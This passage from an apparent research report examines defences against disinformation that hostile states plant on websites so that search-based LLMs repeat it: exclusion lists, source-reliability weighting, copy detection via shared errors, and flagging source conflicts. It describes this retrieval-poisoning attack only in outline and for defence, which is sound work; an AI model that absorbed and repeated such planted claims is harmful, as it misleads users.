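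Counting each source only once can also discard real evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each report is right 65 percent of the time. Together they provide as much evidence as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

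Shao and colleagues then told models to count only the earliest report from each source. In the 744 cases where the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always followed the rule almost exactly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in these cases, but it did better when the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 cases, yet its answers moved closer to the correct probability on average. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on how far the reports depend on each other, how the model weighs them without the instruction, and how it responds when given the instruction.

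### Excluding listed sites

GDI proposes keeping a regularly updated list of sites that hostile states use to plant false stories, and excluding those sites from search results. It tested a list of 191 sites on Claude with 34 questions. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 questions without the list and for one question with it. But the list made no detectable difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claim (10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other), and GDI says the sample was too small to show one.

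The list removed the sites but could not supply the missing reliable coverage. In a data void, the next result may be another site with the same story. If Alyukov and colleagues are right that missing coverage causes most of these failures, exclusion lists alone will not fix them.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) describes a system that chose sources using the company's ratings of 35,000 publishers. The system also checked each question and answer against a database of false claims and gave the model the relevant correction if it found a match. It repeated none of the false claims in response to 30 prompts, while ten leading chatbots repeated them 20 percent of the time.

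NewsGuard sells both sets of data, and its test favoured them because the claims came from influence operations it already tracks. The model could therefore receive a correction written for the exact claim in the question. The result does not show how the system would handle a new falsehood, or how much the publisher ratings contributed. Even for similar claims, zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent.

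### Weighting sources by their record

A system can give sources different weights instead of excluding some of them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the weights without a list or human fact-checkers. Their system answers a set of factual questions separately from each source's documents, then repeats two steps:

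1. Take a vote on each question, with every source having equal weight in the first round.
2. Score each source by how often it agrees with the winning answers, ignoring questions it can't answer, and give it a new weight for the next round.

The weight is this score times the number of sources, minus one. When a user asks a question, the system consults the most reliable sources with relevant documents and takes a weighted vote. In tests with simulated sources of varying reliability, it outperformed ordinary retrieval and unweighted voting.

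However, the formula has no term for copying. Suppose two of five sources are independent and always right. The other three are copies of each other that give the same wrong answer to 20 percent of the questions. The copies win those votes by three to two, so they score 100 percent and the independent sources score 80 percent. Each copy then gets a weight of 4 and each independent source a weight of 3, so the copies win the next round of those votes by 12 to 6. The copies gain more weight because they outnumber the independent sources.

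### Working out who copied whom

Truth discovery is the study of how to estimate which claims are true and which sources are accurate when sources conflict. Some researchers also estimate which sources copy from others. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed an influential method in 2009. It relies on the fact that a question usually has one right answer but many wrong ones. Two accurate sources will often agree on the right answer but rarely make the same mistake independently.

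Suppose two websites are each right 80 percent of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites are independent, the probability that they give the same wrong answer is 0.2² / 10, or 0.004. If the second site copies 80 percent of its answers from the first, that probability rises to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004, or about 0.16. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds that the second site copies from the first by about 40. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5.

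For the three agreeing reports in the worked example, suppose you put the chance of copying between any two of the sites at 10 percent before comparing them. If the two sites have agreed on five correct answers in the past, the chance rises to about 22 percent. If they have also shared one mistake, it rises to 92 percent.

The method then reduces the weight of each report that may be a copy. If every pair of the three sites has that record, the second report counts as 1 − 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.27 of an independent report. The third could have come from either of the others, so it counts as 0.27², or about 0.07. Each full report multiplies the odds by 4, which gives

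odds = 0.25 × 4^(1 + 0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 1.6

or a probability of just over 60 percent. A reader who counted all three reports fully would arrive at 94 percent, and one who knew that the second and third were copies would stay at 50.

In practice, the system isn't told which shared answers are mistakes, so it has to estimate the right answers, each source's accuracy and which sources copied, updating each estimate in turn until they settle. If copies dominate from the start, it may treat their errors as correct, so a few answers verified by people would help. The method also needs a history for each source, which new websites lack. And it can wrongly flag independent sources as copies if they repeat the same popular myth, because common misconceptions are not random mistakes.

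### When the trusted institution is wrong

The main objection to these defences is that a system that trusts institutions more is easier to mislead when an institution is wrong, or when a government or company has captured it. For example, if a government registry published a false date and two residents correctly disputed it, the model fine-tuned by Schuster and colleagues would be more likely to side with the registry. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can be captured, and that people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official account.

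Someone also has to decide which sources to trust. TildeOpen's developers relied partly on lists from public regulators. According to the encyclopedia entry *Global Disinformation Index*, GDI licenses its exclusion list to technology companies and has faced allegations of political bias. The dispute has reached the US courts, and in July 2026 GDI commented on a federal court's decision to stay an immigration policy that had kept its chief executive, Clare Melford, out of the country. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models respond to news brands, calls the commercial ratings it used contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It also warns that people could exploit a model's trust in a brand to spread or suppress content.

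Refusing to judge sources does not solve the problem, because it gives an advantage to whoever publishes the most. Models also already favor some sources, and people can at least challenge a published list. Judging sources by topic would reduce the risk, since a registry can be reliable on birth dates and unreliable on deaths in police custody.

Discounting copies avoids much of the objection because it does not require anyone to rank institutions. It can even reduce the influence of a captured press. If a hundred state newspapers print the same script, they count as one report, and an independent journalist who contradicts it counts as another. Discounting copies is therefore a better first step than a list of trusted outlets, though it cannot show which of the two reports is right.

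A model could also tell the user that its sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model makes a claim that some of its documents support and others contradict, without acknowledging the conflict. On 100 contested questions, GPT-5.4-Mini did this in about 51 percent of its claims. Asking for a balanced answer reduced the figure by only one percentage point. Giving a model feedback about specific conflicts worked better, and also made its answers on TruthfulQA more truthful.

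If a model reports every conflict between sources, one fabricated page can make a settled question look disputed. The model still has to judge whether any evidence supports the dissenting page.
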